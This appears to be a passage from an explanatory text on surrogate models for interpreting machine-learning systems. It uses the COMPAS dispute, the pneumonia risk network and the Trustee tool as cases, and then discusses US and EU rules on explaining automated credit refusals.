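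None of those items is about the defendant's race, so changing race alone could not have settled the dispute between ProPublica and its critics. They disagreed about whether other answers, such as those about family and neighbourhood, raise black defendants' scores by more than age and criminal history can explain. An auditor with access to COMPAS could have varied these answers separately. The two sides had only the scores and public records, and they reached opposite conclusions using two reasonable models of the same scores.

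ProPublica's better-known finding does not depend on a surrogate. Among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. The company replied that black and white defendants with the same score had about the same risk of rearrest. This second dispute is about which measure of fairness matters, so knowing exactly how COMPAS works would not resolve it.

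### The pneumonia network

A false or untested belief can also lead people to reject a model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes such a decision. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network did best. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died 86% of the time, compared with 77% for a logistic regression.

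Another of the models consisted of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern was in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home.

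The researchers concluded that the network must have learned the same pattern, so they decided against using it on patients and chose the logistic regression instead. The inference was plausible, since both models had learned from the same records. But the rule-based model had learned from what happened to the patients, not from the network's answers, so it was not a surrogate of the network and its rules were only indirect evidence about the network. A direct test would have been to change only the asthma entry in some patients' records and see whether the network's estimate of the risk fell.

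Even with such a test, the researchers might still have rejected the network. Caruana and colleagues explain that the researchers could have corrected the problem with asthma, but worried about similar patterns they did not know of. For example, the network might have learned something equally dangerous about pregnant women that did not appear in the rules. Querying the network can reveal how it treats asthma, but only if someone thinks to check. A surrogate can suggest what to check, though its answers also need checking.

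### Trees that exposed shortcuts

Researchers in network security have used surrogates in this way. Their models do tasks such as detecting attacks in internet traffic, and many score very well on test data. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues suspected that some of these scores were misleading. A model may take a shortcut by relying on a quirk in how the data was collected. If all the attacks in a dataset came from one laboratory machine, a model could recognize the machine instead of the attack. It would do well on test data from the same source and fail elsewhere.

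Their program, Trustee, which they presented in 2022, takes a model and its training data and fits a decision tree. It has two safeguards against a misleading tree:

- It looks for a tree that is both small and faithful. For classifiers, it measures fidelity with the F1 score, which counts both missed and false detections of a class, so a constant surrogate cannot score well just because most traffic is harmless.
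- It fits several candidate trees and chooses the one that agrees most with the others on average. This makes the result depend less on the particular sample used to fit it.

Trustee produces a surrogate tree and an accompanying report, which an expert then reads. Jacobs and colleagues applied it to published models with public code and data, and found examples of shortcuts, reliance on accidental correlations, and failure on traffic unlike the training data. Here the surrogates corrected the false belief that a high test score meant the models had learned to recognize the right patterns.

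A single shortcut is enough to show that a model is untrustworthy, but a model can't be trusted just because its tree has no visible shortcut. A suspicious split also needs to be confirmed, which an expert can do by changing that feature in some of the traffic and running the model again.

Trustee needs the training data, so it is mainly useful to developers and to outsiders studying models with public data. Someone who buys a security product usually has neither the vendor's data nor permission to inspect the model, but does have real traffic on which to measure a tree's fidelity.

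### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a US lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the principal ones. According to the regulation's official interpretations, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, or tick the closest item on a standard form in place of the actual reason. It does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

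The loan tree from the first section shows how a surrogate could lead a bank to break these rules. The network refuses five of the ten applicants, and the bank might try to read its reasons off the tree:

| Applicant | Income | Late payments | Reason according to the tree | What lowered the network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 20 | 0 | Low income | Low income |
| E | 52 | 3 | None, since the tree predicts "repay" | Mainly late payments |
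| F | 40 | 2 | Income and late payments | Income and late payments |
| H | 33 | 1 | None, since the tree predicts "repay" | Income and a late payment |
| J | 22 | 4 | Low income | Mainly late payments |

The tree gives suitable reasons to only two of the five, although it agrees with the network on seven of the ten applicants. It cannot explain the refusals of E and H. For J, it makes the right prediction but gives an incomplete reason. Four late payments, which the tree does not mention, reduced J's score by 4 points, so even an income of 60 would not have been enough. Measuring fidelity would have revealed the problem with E and H but not the one with J.

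Regulation B does not prescribe how a lender should find the reasons in its notices, so it does not prohibit a surrogate whose fidelity on real applicants is unknown. The lender is still responsible if the notices are inaccurate. The lender also has little excuse for not knowing the fidelity, because it regularly receives real applications and could test the surrogate on a random sample of them, although it would still have to check the reasons separately.

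In Circular 2022-03 (Federal Register, 2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. Under a footnote, lenders could use explanations that approximate a model, as surrogates do, but "must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations", so a surrogate of unknown fidelity would not have met the requirement.

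The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, together with dozens of other guidance documents, and does not appear to have reissued it. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes the withdrawals as "not necessarily final" and says the agency wanted to reduce the burden on companies and its own enforcement. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, because the circular only interpreted the Act and Regulation B. Other federal agencies, the states and applicants can still enforce the law. But lenders no longer have an official statement that they must validate their approximations, and the CFPB has become less likely to take action.

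A later change to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. The CFPB's official summary lists amendments on disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programs, but none on refusal notices. Disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages one group, whether or not anyone intended it. According to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the new rule effectively ends liability for disparate impact under the Act.

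This probably makes wrong-feature errors more important in court. To show disparate impact, an applicant could start from the approval rates of two groups, which don't require a surrogate to calculate. For a claim that a lender deliberately treated people differently because of race, it matters whether the model uses race or a feature that the lender chose as a substitute. A surrogate can easily get this wrong in either direction. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a November warning from the Federal Reserve that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending.

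The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires disclosures that are easy to mistake for an explanation of the lender's model. It applies to anyone who refuses a person something because of a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers, according to a second CFPB circular in the Federal Register (2024). A lender that relied on a credit score must disclose the score and usually up to four factors that lowered it. These factors have to explain the credit score, so a surrogate of the lender's own network cannot supply them, however faithful it is. Listing them does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, because the lender may have refused the applicant for another reason.

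An amended AI law takes effect in Colorado on 1 January 2027. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes. A bank can meet these requirements without a surrogate, so they don't prevent it from using one of unknown fidelity. The data could help a customer notice a wrong income figure, but a list of 23 correct figures would not show which of them led to the refusal.

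### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer as a poor risk.

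The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer's data. A complicated formula or a description of every step would not be enough, and presumably neither would an exact tree with millions of leaves. A small surrogate is easier to understand, but it may not describe what the company actually applied, and the company cannot show that it does without knowing the surrogate's fidelity on real applicants. The ruling therefore gives a customer good grounds for challenging a surrogate whose fidelity is unknown, although the Court did not set a minimum fidelity or require any particular test.

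The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. A company can find this out by querying its network. It does not need a surrogate, and using one could give the wrong answer. For example, the loan tree implies that applicant F, who has two late payments, would need an income above 50,000, but the network would accept any income above 45,000.

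Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the ruling, they must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. An authority that obtained the network this way could test a surrogate with its own queries. If the company also supplied a random sample of applicants, the authority could measure the surrogate's fidelity.

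Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions made partly by people. If an organization bases a decision on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, and the decision seriously affects someone, that person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

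Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date, but refused applicants may not be able to rely on it yet. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for systems like credit scoring. The proposal did not change Article 86's date, but it would postpone the rule that defines which systems are high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that until that rule applies, there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover.

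Article 86 does not mention fidelity, so a bank would not break the rule merely by never testing its surrogate. A surrogate that named the wrong features would misstate the main elements of the decision, and its explanation would hardly be meaningful. But the applicant would have to show that the explanation was wrong, which is difficult for someone who has seen only one of the network's decisions.
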